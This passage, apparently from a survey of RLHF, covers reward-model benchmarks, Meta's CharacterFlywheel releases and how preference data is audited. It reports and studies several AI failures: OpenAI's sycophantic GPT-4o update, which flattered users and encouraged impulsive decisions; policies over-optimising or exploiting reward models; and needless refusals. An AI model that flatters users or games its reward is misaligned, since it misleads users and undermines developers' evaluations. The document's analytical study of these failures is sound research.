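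**Errors inherited over rounds.** More labels average out random mistakes but not consistent ones. If a judge wrongly prefers a confident tone in 5% of pairs, 100,000 labels contain 5,000 errors that all push the policy the same way, and the next round starts from a more confident policy. Skywork's reward model scored higher after eight iterations with human guidance than after eight without it. This is the closest measurement of inherited error, but it is indirect because the gap includes everything people contributed. The obvious remedy is to keep adding human labels on the latest responses. Liu, Shi and Sun describe recent work that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, with proofs that this can recover human preferences under certain conditions.

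### Where synthetic pairs match human ones

The best evidence that AI labels can replace human ones comes from summarization and helpful dialogue, when the judge is much larger than the policy. In those comparisons, human and AI labels were applied to the same responses, and people couldn't tell which resulting policy was better. There is also a good case for synthetic pairs when someone can write down what counts as correct, such as a word limit or a statute, because the label then depends less on the judge's taste.

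There is much less evidence for humour, tact and other qualities judged by people's reactions. Skywork's unaided judges matched its gold labels less often on subjective pairs than on objective ones. Neither CAPS nor SpecAlign had people compare the final policies, and Lee and colleagues' experiment covered a single round with models from 2023. None of these experiments provides an equally clean comparison for a policy as capable as its judge over several rounds.

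A fairly simple way to make such a comparison would be to have an AI judge relabel the HelpSteer3 pairs, train the same policy on each set of labels, and ask people to compare the resulting policies' responses without knowing which policy wrote which. Researchers could then repeat the process with new responses from each policy. A cheaper check is to collect human labels on pairs where the judge is most likely to be wrong, such as a short, accurate answer against a long, padded one. With 400 such pairs, researchers could estimate how often the judge agrees with people to within about four percentage points, which is enough to detect a strong preference for length before training amplifies it.

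## How is the system evaluated while the rounds continue?

A few hundred human labels can show whether an AI judge prefers long answers, but each round also ends with a bigger decision, which is whether to release the new policy. Developers usually run the cheap checks first and leave live users until last:

| Check | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out human labels | How often the reward model predicts annotators' choices | Responses unlike the labelled ones, and mistakes that annotators share |
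| Benchmarks | Accuracy on fixed questions with known answers | Any quality that nobody has written a test for |
| Side-by-side human judgement | Which policy's responses people prefer | Errors annotators don't look up, and effects that take weeks to appear |
| A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get different versions | What users do with each version | Harm that users enjoy or don't notice |
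| Monitoring after release, with the option of a rollback | Problems that appear only at full scale | Nothing in principle, but users meet the problem first |

### Held-out labels go out of date

Meta's CharacterFlywheel project trains the models behind AI characters that people design and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, tested four successive reward models from the project, each trained on all the comparisons up to its date. In these comparisons, annotators read an existing conversation and judged the last response:

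| Reward model's latest data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model was right nearly three quarters of the time on September's comparisons, but 57% of the time on October's. When annotators chatted with the character themselves, accuracy on future batches was 50% to 55%, which is close to guessing. Retraining fixed the problem each time, with almost no loss of accuracy on older batches. The most informative test is therefore to score the model on each new batch before adding that batch to the training data.

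Noise in the test labels can also hide real progress. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from only 59.0% to 60.2% when they tested it against one randomly chosen annotator's label, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Training on unanimous labels instead of random single ones made no difference, so a developer with a limited budget should probably use the extra judgements for the test set. Unanimous pairs are easier than average, though, so the 71% overstates how well the model predicts ordinary choices.

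### RewardBench and the trouble with high scores

Fresh labels take time to collect, so developers also use fixed benchmarks. The best known is *RewardBench* (2024). Each item is a preference pair, and a reward model passes the item if it scores the chosen response higher. The 2,985 prompts cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Some coding items pair a correct program with a buggy one, and the safety items include both requests that a model should refuse and ones it shouldn't.

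Leading reward models soon scored above 90% on RewardBench, and the differences between their scores became largely uninformative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results after RLHF.

Liu et al.'s Skywork-Reward-V2 paper compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and a set of newer benchmarks. Over the full range, models that did well on RewardBench tended to do well elsewhere. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the other benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as an AI judge, scored 84.2 on RewardBench, while the open reward model LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 95.0. On the six other benchmarks, Claude averaged 68.5 and the open model 67.0.

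A weak correlation at the top is partly to be expected, because the top models all score between 90 and 95. The 31 models are also less varied than they might appear. Of the top 20 on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data, so they may share weaknesses that RewardBench doesn't test.

### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder test. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users, which makes it less likely that a reward model has trained on them. Most items have one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. The last column shows the scores of the best model in the paper, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which averaged 84.1:

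| Domain | Items | What the reward model has to reject | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Responses that two language models independently judged inaccurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Responses that break a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong answers, found by majority vote and then checked by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Responses that comply or refuse when they shouldn't | 96.7 |
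| Focus | 495 | Responses to a slightly altered version of the prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | 81.2 |

The ties domain tests the size of score gaps as well as their direction. For example, the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. A good reward model should score them all above any wrong answer, with larger gaps between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Suppose a reward model scores "red" 3 points above "green" but "green" only 1 point above "brown". It ranks the right answers above the wrong one, but a policy trained on it gains more reward from always answering "red" instead of "green" than from answering "green" instead of "brown".

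Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, though much of the drop could come from the new format, in which a model must rank the correct response above three wrong ones instead of one. An older Skywork model scored 93.1% on RewardBench and 71.8% on RewardBench 2. If it ranked the correct response above each wrong one 93.1% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would rank it above all three 81% of the time. The format would then account for 12 of the 21 points. The rest presumably comes from harder questions, and perhaps from developers having tuned their models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues suspect such tuning because scores on the two benchmarks agreed more closely for reward models their team had trained than for other developers' models.

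The same could eventually happen to RewardBench 2. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the ties, uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 items to develop evaluation skills for AI judges, and tests the judges on the rest. The test items are separate from the development items, but both sets come from the same benchmark, so the result may not carry over to other data.

### The best reward model on paper may be the wrong one

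Malik and colleagues tested what RewardBench 2 scores predict. They used one policy, the supervised version of Tulu 3 8B, to write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the response it scored highest. Reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores tended to pick better responses, with a correlation of 0.87.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result when the researchers trained the same policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and direct preference optimisation on the same preference data had raised it to 60.3. PPO produced about the same result with any suitable reward model, whether that model scored 49.8 or 68.5 on RewardBench 2. A very low score suggested that PPO would do poorly, but above a decent level, a higher score did not improve the result.

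The policy improved much less when its reward model came from a different line of models, even if that reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked badly for the Tulu 3 8B policy, even though both models come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. A reward model trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse. Lowering the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap.

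A mismatch may matter more for PPO than for best-of-16 sampling because PPO changes what the policy writes. The finding comes from one 8-billion-parameter policy and reward models that split text into tokens the same way, so it may not hold for other models. Malik and colleagues advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own model, rather than downloading the reward model itself.

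They also found that eight of their eighteen best reward models were trained for two passes over the data, which qualifies the usual advice to train for only one.

### Fifteen versions of CharacterFlywheel

No benchmark has a correct answer for whether a chat character is enjoyable, so Nie and colleagues defined their goal as engagement, meaning how many people use the characters and how much. They built 15 versions, starting in January 2024. Most of the paper dates the last version to April 2025, but the introduction gives September. Meta tested the first seven versions before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and released the other eight to live users.

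Each cycle worked as follows:

1. A program took recent conversations, removed private or unsafe ones, dropped near-duplicates and rebalanced the rest. No character could supply more than 3% of them, and at least 10% had to be first exchanges.
2. Annotators chose the more engaging of two responses, flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor responses. A filter removed pairs that differed too much in features such as length or number of emojis.
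3. Meta refitted its reward models on the old and new comparisons.
4. The reward model picked the best of several responses to recent prompts, and Meta fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model on the ones it picked. A small amount of direct preference optimisation fixed urgent problems, and reinforcement learning followed.
5. Candidates went through benchmarks, comparisons with the previous version and a live test.

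Meta trained two kinds of preference model. The pointwise model scores each response separately, like the Bradley–Terry reward models described earlier. The pairwise model takes both responses as input and predicts which one people would choose. Only the pointwise model supplied rewards during reinforcement learning, but Meta used both to compare each new policy with the previous one. If a policy has learned to exploit a quirk of the pointwise model, the pairwise model may not share it, and their results will then differ. But both models started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama and were trained on the same kind of annotation, so both would probably repeat any errors that annotators made consistently.

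Before launch, Meta also had annotators chat with two versions at once and choose the better response at each turn. The conversation then continued from one of the two responses at random, so that neither version determined its course. People preferred each new version to the previous one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model had predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. It takes about 1,500 independent judgements to distinguish 52.5% from 50%, and about 240,000 to distinguish 50.2%. Progress is easier to see against a fixed opponent, GPT-4o, which the third version beat in 37.4% of comparisons and the seventh in 46.2%.

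Training for conversation made the models worse at mathematics and programming. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a test of hard mathematics and 66.6% on a test of simple programming, while the general Llama 3 model of the same size scored 68.0% and 86.0%. These losses may not matter to the designers, since few people ask a fictional character to write code. The models got better at staying in character. An AI judge found that the second version broke its character's instructions in 26.6% of responses and the eighth in 5.8%, although a broader test still found violations in about 16% of the last version's responses.

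### What the live tests measured

For each A/B test, Meta usually gave the new version to 10% of users and the current one to another 10%, and compared them over seven days. It used two measures:

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar{Y}_i,\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of users in the group, $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of periods in which user $i$ engaged, and $S_i$ is that user's total engagement. $A_i$ is 1 if the user had any engagement and 0 otherwise. Breadth therefore averages over all users, while depth averages only over active ones. The paper defines engagement only in general terms, so readers can't tell whether depth counts messages, minutes or something else.

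Depth can mislead because a new version may change who is active. Suppose 50 users engage for 10 minutes each, giving a depth of 10. A better version keeps them just as engaged and attracts 10 more people for a minute each, so depth falls to 510/60 = 8.5. Conversely, a version that drives casual users away would raise depth. Reporting breadth alongside depth usually reveals such cases.

Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved both breadth and depth. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but preference training wasn't the only change. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% in its own test. In version 10 the model began offering pictures unprompted, and Nie and colleagues call this the main reason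 breadth rose a further 2.1%.

To isolate the effect of refreshing the prompts, Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same starting point. One used reinforcement-learning prompts from conversations with the latest version, and the other used prompts from conversations with older versions. The recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is one of the few experiments on freshness that measure real people's behaviour, but it did not test refreshing the human judgements.

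### Version 12

The exception was version 12, which left breadth unchanged (+0.05%) and lowered depth by 2.9%. Before its release, it had looked like the biggest improvement yet. A reward model trained on user conversations scored it above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts, compared with the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. A second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, scored it higher only 43.7% of the time.

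Nie and colleagues diagnose over-optimisation, in which training pushed the policy into responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. The disagreement that pointed to this came from reward models trained on different conversations, which suggests that a useful cross-check should vary the data as well as the type of model.

Meta now treats a large gap between the two reward models, or an unusually high win rate, as a warning sign. It aims for a win rate of about 60% and sets a limit of 65%, although the paper gives the limit as 70% elsewhere. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and did well. But the limit is based on one failure, and Meta made other changes at the same time, such as revising the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data after emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12.

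The emojis also show that the reward model isn't always the cause of an unwanted style. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They think this happened because the policy copies the style of earlier turns in the conversation. They now also clean the prompts, and they count stylistic features such as emojis in the policy's responses at each stage of training.

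### Why a thumbs-up can mislead

Live users leave far more reactions than annotators can produce, so it is tempting to train on them directly. Meta trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, react with a heart or write a comment. In a small study, predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up mostly agreed with the preference model about which version was better. But Nie and colleagues found several reasons not to use them as rewards in reinforcement learning:

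- Users often ignore a useful clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-ups come at the end of a conversation, when people are saying thank you or good night, so the predictor learns to reward flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities such as romantic role play and image requests, so the predictor can do well by recognising the activity without judging the response.
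- A user who is already pleased may approve of a mediocre response, and the predictor gives too much weight to this earlier mood.

Meta therefore used the two better signals only to help choose responses for fine-tuning, where the policy has less opportunity to exploit them.

Feedback also comes only from users who find the button and understand it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 AI products that ask for feedback and found that the forms were often hard to find and unclearly worded. A thumbs-down with no comment could mean that the answer was false, rude or slow to arrive.

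Even a sincere and correctly interpreted reaction can't reflect what the user doesn't know. In Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (2026), small language models learned each night from attempts that a separate model had judged successful based on users' reactions. In a simulated customer-service test, customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had made the change they asked for. Of the attempts the agent learned from, 80% were failures for which the customer had thanked it. The separate model had interpreted these reactions correctly, but the customers were mistaken about the outcome. The users were simulated and the largest agent had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the 80% isn't an estimate for commercial chatbots. But the same problem affects anyone who asks a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer.

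### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

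OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is much more detailed. Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

According to the second post, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

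Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and each of three changes favours the flattering answer by 0.4. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 with any one change and by 0.2 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training pushes the policy towards flattery. Testing each change separately would never reveal this reversal. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published the actual weights, so outsiders can't confirm which change mattered most.

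OpenAI had run most of the checks in the table at the start of this section. The offline test results generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers, who try out each new model by hand, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, though the company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems. It weighed a few testers' unease against the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

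Meta's reward model favoured version 12 of CharacterFlywheel, but the A/B test showed that users engaged with it less. OpenAI's A/B test, by contrast, counted in favour of the flawed GPT-4o update because users liked it. A live test is good at finding faults that annoy users within a week, but it won't find a fault that pleases them unless the developer measures something other than their approval.

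OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, hallucination or personality, can now block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- The release process will include tests for sycophancy.
- Expert testers' impressions will carry more weight, and some updates will go first to volunteers.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.
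- Long-term satisfaction will count for much more when OpenAI uses feedback.

The first promise addresses the mistake most directly, but it depends on judgement, because testers will often feel that a new model is slightly off and OpenAI gives no rule for when that should stop a release. The rollback went fairly smoothly because the old version was still available and OpenAI was watching usage closely, but it couldn't reverse the effects of advice that people had already acted on.

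### Is engagement a sound target?

Nie and colleagues make a reasonable case for measuring engagement. A program can check a mathematical answer, but nothing comparable exists for conversation, and without some measurable outcome developers can't tell whether they are making progress. Randomised tests of engagement show what large groups of people do, rather than what annotators guess they would like. Large numbers of people choose to use such products. Meta also ran safety checks at each stage, and needless refusals in user conversations fell from over 20% to under 5% while engagement rose.

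The objection is that people can use something more without being better off. Someone may return to a character because the conversations are fun, or because they are lonely and the character never disagrees with them. Both kinds of use raise breadth and depth. OpenAI lists emotional over-reliance among its concerns about sycophancy, and the users who tried its sycophantic update liked it. Meta's paper reports no measure of users' well-being. It counts a rise in responses with positive sentiment, from about 45% to 60%, as an improvement, but none of the response measures it lists would distinguish warmth from flattery.

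A seven-day test is also too short to settle the matter, because dependence would probably take longer to develop and would look like success in the meantime. Meta could keep a randomly chosen group on an older version for several months, then ask both groups about loneliness, time with friends and whether they wished they had used the characters less. If the newer version raised engagement without worsening these answers, the case for using engagement as a measure would be much stronger. Until someone does this, a fall in engagement is good evidence that a new version is worse, but a rise is much weaker evidence that it is better for users.

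### AI judges overlook corrections

Meta used AI judges for several checks, including checks for refusals and broken character instructions, and many developers use them to compare whole policies. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) identifies a kind of improvement that these judges often miss.

Researchers took responses to 500 difficult prompts and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, insert a fault into each one in four different ways. In one example, a command meant to delete inactive accounts was changed to delete every account. The same model then revised each faulty response twice, once with a simulated user's correction and once without. It fixed 95.6% of the faults with the correction and 86.3% without. But the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the revision made without the correction in 37.8% of comparisons and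 the one made with it in 27.2%, and called the rest ties.

The judge's preference could be reasonable when both revisions had fixed the fault, so the researchers looked at the 205 cases in which only the revision with the correction had fixed it. The judge picked that revision 54.6% of the time. When a much weaker model, Qwen3-8B, made the revisions, the judge picked the fixed one 80.9% of the time. The gap probably arises because faults that Gemini Flash can't find unaided are also hard for the judge, a stronger related model, to notice, while Qwen's failures are easier to see.

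The judge preferred the original response to the faulty one at least 96% of the time when one of these faults was the only difference. But revisions change many things at once, and those made without a correction contained more style changes, which seem to have made the faults harder for the judge to detect.

On corrections from real conversations, the judge picked the only fixed response in 34% of cases for Gemini Flash and 54% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable because a model decided which responses counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with a person (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted faults). The experiments also tested revisions rather than trained policies. If the result carries over to training, a developer could improve a policy by training it on users' corrections, use an AI judge to compare it with the old one, and wrongly conclude that the training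 had failed. Checking whether the specific faults users reported are gone would avoid this error better than asking which response is better overall.

### Repeated release as a hidden reward

Users can affect later models even if a developer never trains on their reactions. People are more likely to publish a chatbot's answer if it works, and published answers end up in the web text that later models train on. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, show that this selection is mathematically a form of reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, the update for $N$ responses is

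$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for response $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$. Suppose the reward is 1 for responses that people keep and 0 for the rest. The discarded responses drop out of the sum, and what remains points in the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning on the kept ones. Responses from older versions fit the same scheme if the formula gives them suitable weights.

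The researchers tested the effect with a 4-billion-parameter model on three kinds of planning puzzle. A program kept the correct solutions, the next version trained on them, and the process repeated five times. The number of puzzles solved roughly tripled for two kinds of puzzle and rose fivefold for the third. The experiment shows that selection can work, but not how strong it is on the open web, because the researchers tested the model on the same puzzles it had practised on and a program is a far more reliable filter than the public.

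Corrêa and colleagues worry that nobody writes this reward down. If people mostly share answers that are funny, flattering or outrageous, later models will learn from those, even where this conflicts with safety training.

Release decisions select in a similar way. Suppose a developer trains many candidates, none of them on engagement data, and releases only those that do well in an engagement test. If each new version starts from the last one released, or trains on its conversations, the series is gradually selected for engagement even though no reward model includes it. A record of what the process rewarded would therefore have to include the rejected candidates and their test results as well as the preference pairs.

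## What can be learned by inspecting the preference data?

Preference data records which responses the developer rewarded, so reading it partly shows what the developer wanted the model to become. Thousands of comparisons together reveal patterns that nobody wrote into the guidelines. But the chosen and rejected texts alone don't show who made the choice, what instructions they had, or whether somebody changed the label later.

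### What a useful record contains

Take an invented comparison. The prompt is "My landlord has kept my deposit for six weeks. That's illegal, right?" Response A says yes and suggests suing. Response B says it depends on the country and asks where the user lives. A full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt source | An annotator, who wrote it for this task |
| Response sources | A from the policy of 2 March, B from the policy of 9 March |
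| First judgement | Annotator 212, 11 March: B is slightly better |
| Guidelines | Version 3, which asks for direct answers |
| Reason | "A just tells me what I want to hear" |
| Later change | 20 April: a filter reversed the label because the reward model scored A 2.1 points higher |
| Final label | A chosen, B rejected |

If a dataset keeps only the prompt, the two responses and the final label, an auditor can't tell whether a filter changed the annotator's choice. For example, an annotator might prefer a careful answer to a flattering one, only for a filter to reverse the label. An auditor who saw only the final label might conclude that annotators like agreement, but retraining them wouldn't fix the problem because the filter caused it.

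The prompt source shows whether the data reflect what users ask, and the model versions show how close each pair of responses is to on-policy. Dates matter because annotators' standards can drift. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to address this. The guideline version is needed to distinguish drift from a change in instructions.

Some checks take much less work. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a teaching text, has students look for duplicates and malformed pairs, read the licence, and find out whether people or programs supplied the labels. It also has them put related pairs in the same set, either training or test, so that they don't test the reward model on near-copies of its training data.

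Developers can lose track of where a label came from when they merge datasets. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a mixture of about 796,000 pairs from eight sources. GPT-4 labelled at least 45% of them, Anthropic's annotators 14%, and Reddit users 12%. Someone who found a preference for jokes in the merged data would need the source field to trace it to Reddit.

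### Two errors that came to light

UltraFeedback, the open dataset with GPT-4's ratings, shows why it is useful to store the reasons for ratings. In late 2023 the data-labelling company Argilla sorted the dataset's responses by overall score and read those at the top. Some had the highest possible score, 10, alongside a very negative written critique. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, and UltraFeedback's creators corrected the scores that December, but other developers had already trained models on them. Without the critiques, the high scores for bad responses would have looked like odd preferences on GPT-4's part rather than errors in the data.

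Errors are harder to confirm when the record doesn't include the question that annotators answered. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) searched the training part of Anthropic's published comparisons for labels that contradict those of similar pairs. It flagged about 8,500 records, and a language model compared each with the similar pair that contradicted it most. The model confirmed a contradiction in 41% of cases, identifying 3,873 flawed records. In some of them, annotators had apparently preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal.

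The language model marked flagged records as faulty 32.4% of the time, compared with 14.9% for records picked at random, so the search does find suspicious labels. But 14.9% is high for random records. Either about one in seven of Anthropic's labels is faulty, or the model marks too many correct labels as faulty. The flagged records make up 5.3% of the data, so the search must have covered about 160,000 comparisons, which includes both the helpfulness and harmlessness data. Some labels marked as faulty could therefore be correct, since an annotator asked only which response was more helpful could reasonably have chosen the one that complied with a harmful request.

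### Testing for a bias that someone already suspects

The best-known biases in human choices are towards longer responses and agreement with the user. To test for a length bias, an auditor can first count how often annotators chose the longer response. The auditor then has to repeat the count among pairs of similar accuracy, because annotators may have chosen the longer answer just for the extra information it contains.

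*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method to test whether annotators favoured responses that agreed with the user. A language model labelled about 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs for features such as truthfulness, tone and whether each response matched the user's beliefs. In a regression predicting the annotators' choices from these features, matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors.

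Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct than sycophancy. Sycophancy reflects a human weakness that developers often don't think to cover in their instructions, and the users who liked the flattering GPT-4o update presumably shared it. Lambert also mentions prefix bias, in which the opening of a response influences the choice too much.

Tests like these find only the patterns someone thought to look for. A developer who tests only for length and flattery, for example, won't discover that annotators also dislike clarifying questions.

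### Finding preferences that nobody suspected

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method that doesn't need a list of suspected biases.

First, a program turns each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features. It uses only about four features for each pair, which pushes each feature towards representing a single recognisable difference between the responses, such as the use of emojis.

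Second, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the paired responses differ. Another model checks the description on 300 other pairs, and the method drops any description that doesn't match the feature's values.

Third, a regression estimates whether the feature predicts the choice:

$$P(A\text{ chosen})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in response A relative to B, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count, included so that the estimate compares responses of equal length. Both are scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If $\beta_j$ is 0.5, an increase of one standard deviation in $z_j$ raises response A's chance of being chosen from 50% to 62%.

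The first two steps don't use the labels. They show which preferences a dataset can measure, because annotators can't express a preference between polite and rude responses if every response is polite. Movva and colleagues illustrate this with two datasets whose annotators were all told to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with deliberately different values, and these responses differ more in content. A developer can run both steps before paying for any labels.

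The researchers analysed seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results, in percentage points of predicted win rate:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
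| Anthropic's comparisons | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

Several preferences reverse from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred in the Reddit and Chatbot Arena data but less likely in Anthropic's. A critical stance, which the researchers treat as the opposite of sycophancy, is favored on Reddit and disfavored in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found therefore depends on who is judging and what they are judging.

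The sustainability result shows why an auditor also has to read the examples. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts, so annotators were probably rejecting answers that went off topic. Indifference to the environment would be a surprising explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers about recycling.

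The 32 features achieve about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. That is a lot for a list a person can read in a few minutes, but it leaves a third of the predictable part of people's choices unexplained. Embeddings also contain little information about whether an answer is correct, so the method suits questions of taste much better than mathematics or code. The effects are correlations, but a reward model also learns from correlations, so they still help predict what it might reward.

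Community Alignment also has an ID for each annotator, so researchers can estimate how many annotators share a preference, which they couldn't do from anonymous labels. Responses written in paragraphs do much worse in this dataset than ones with bullet points, but the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

### Correcting the labels

An audit is more useful if its findings can be used to fix the data. Movva and colleagues found that the feature for refusals on Chatbot Arena mostly picked out pairs in which one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other complied. Users overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the clearest cases and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified data.

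On the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, the model's accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its accuracy on the other parts stayed within the margin of error. The original score was well below chance, which means that the model had learned to prefer unsafe responses, and a small number of labels was enough to undo much of that. However, 46.2% is far below the 96.7% of the best model in the benchmark's paper. The researchers also didn't train a policy.

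Chatbot Arena also ranks models by how often users prefer them, using Elo ratings, as in chess. Reversing the labels raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rating by 112 points, enough to turn an even match into a 66% chance of winning. Of 30 models, 16 had their ratings change by at least 50 points.

Reversing a label replaces the user's actual preference with the researchers' view of what the model should do. Calling this a correction assumes that the user was wrong. There are good reasons to overrule a user who wants help with a crime, but developers could use the same technique to remove any preference they found inconvenient.

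### Compressing a dataset into principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) produces a short list of written principles instead of a table of effects. The method reverses Constitutional AI, which uses principles to generate labels. A language model reads stored pairs and suggests rules that would explain each choice, such as "prefer the more concise response". A program groups the suggestions that mean the same thing, and an AI judge tests one rule from each group against the stored choices. The final list contains the rules that best predict those choices.

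The AI judge labels the pairs again using only the principles, which tests the whole list. Suppose it matches 60% of the stored choices without the list and 75% with it. The list then accounts for the extra 15 percentage points, and the other 60% comes from preferences the judge already shares with the annotators.

The most obvious use of such a list is to compare it with the guidelines. If the guidelines rank accuracy first but the principle that best predicts the annotators' choices is "prefer the more confident response", the annotators either misunderstood their instructions or couldn't check the facts. But if two qualities usually occur together, a list can predict the choices well and still name the wrong one.

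Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI and report that theirs found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the unsafe preferences on Chatbot Arena. An independent comparison would be useful, since Movva and colleagues were evaluating their own method.

### Asking people whether the inferred reason is right

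Many reasons can explain the same choice, so one remedy is to ask the person why they made it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method for stating what a preference model infers from each choice and letting the person correct it.

A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. It then compares options on each dimension, and a program finds the direction in the embeddings that best matches each set of comparisons. If a preference model uses only these directions, its results can be described in words, such as "you love suspense".

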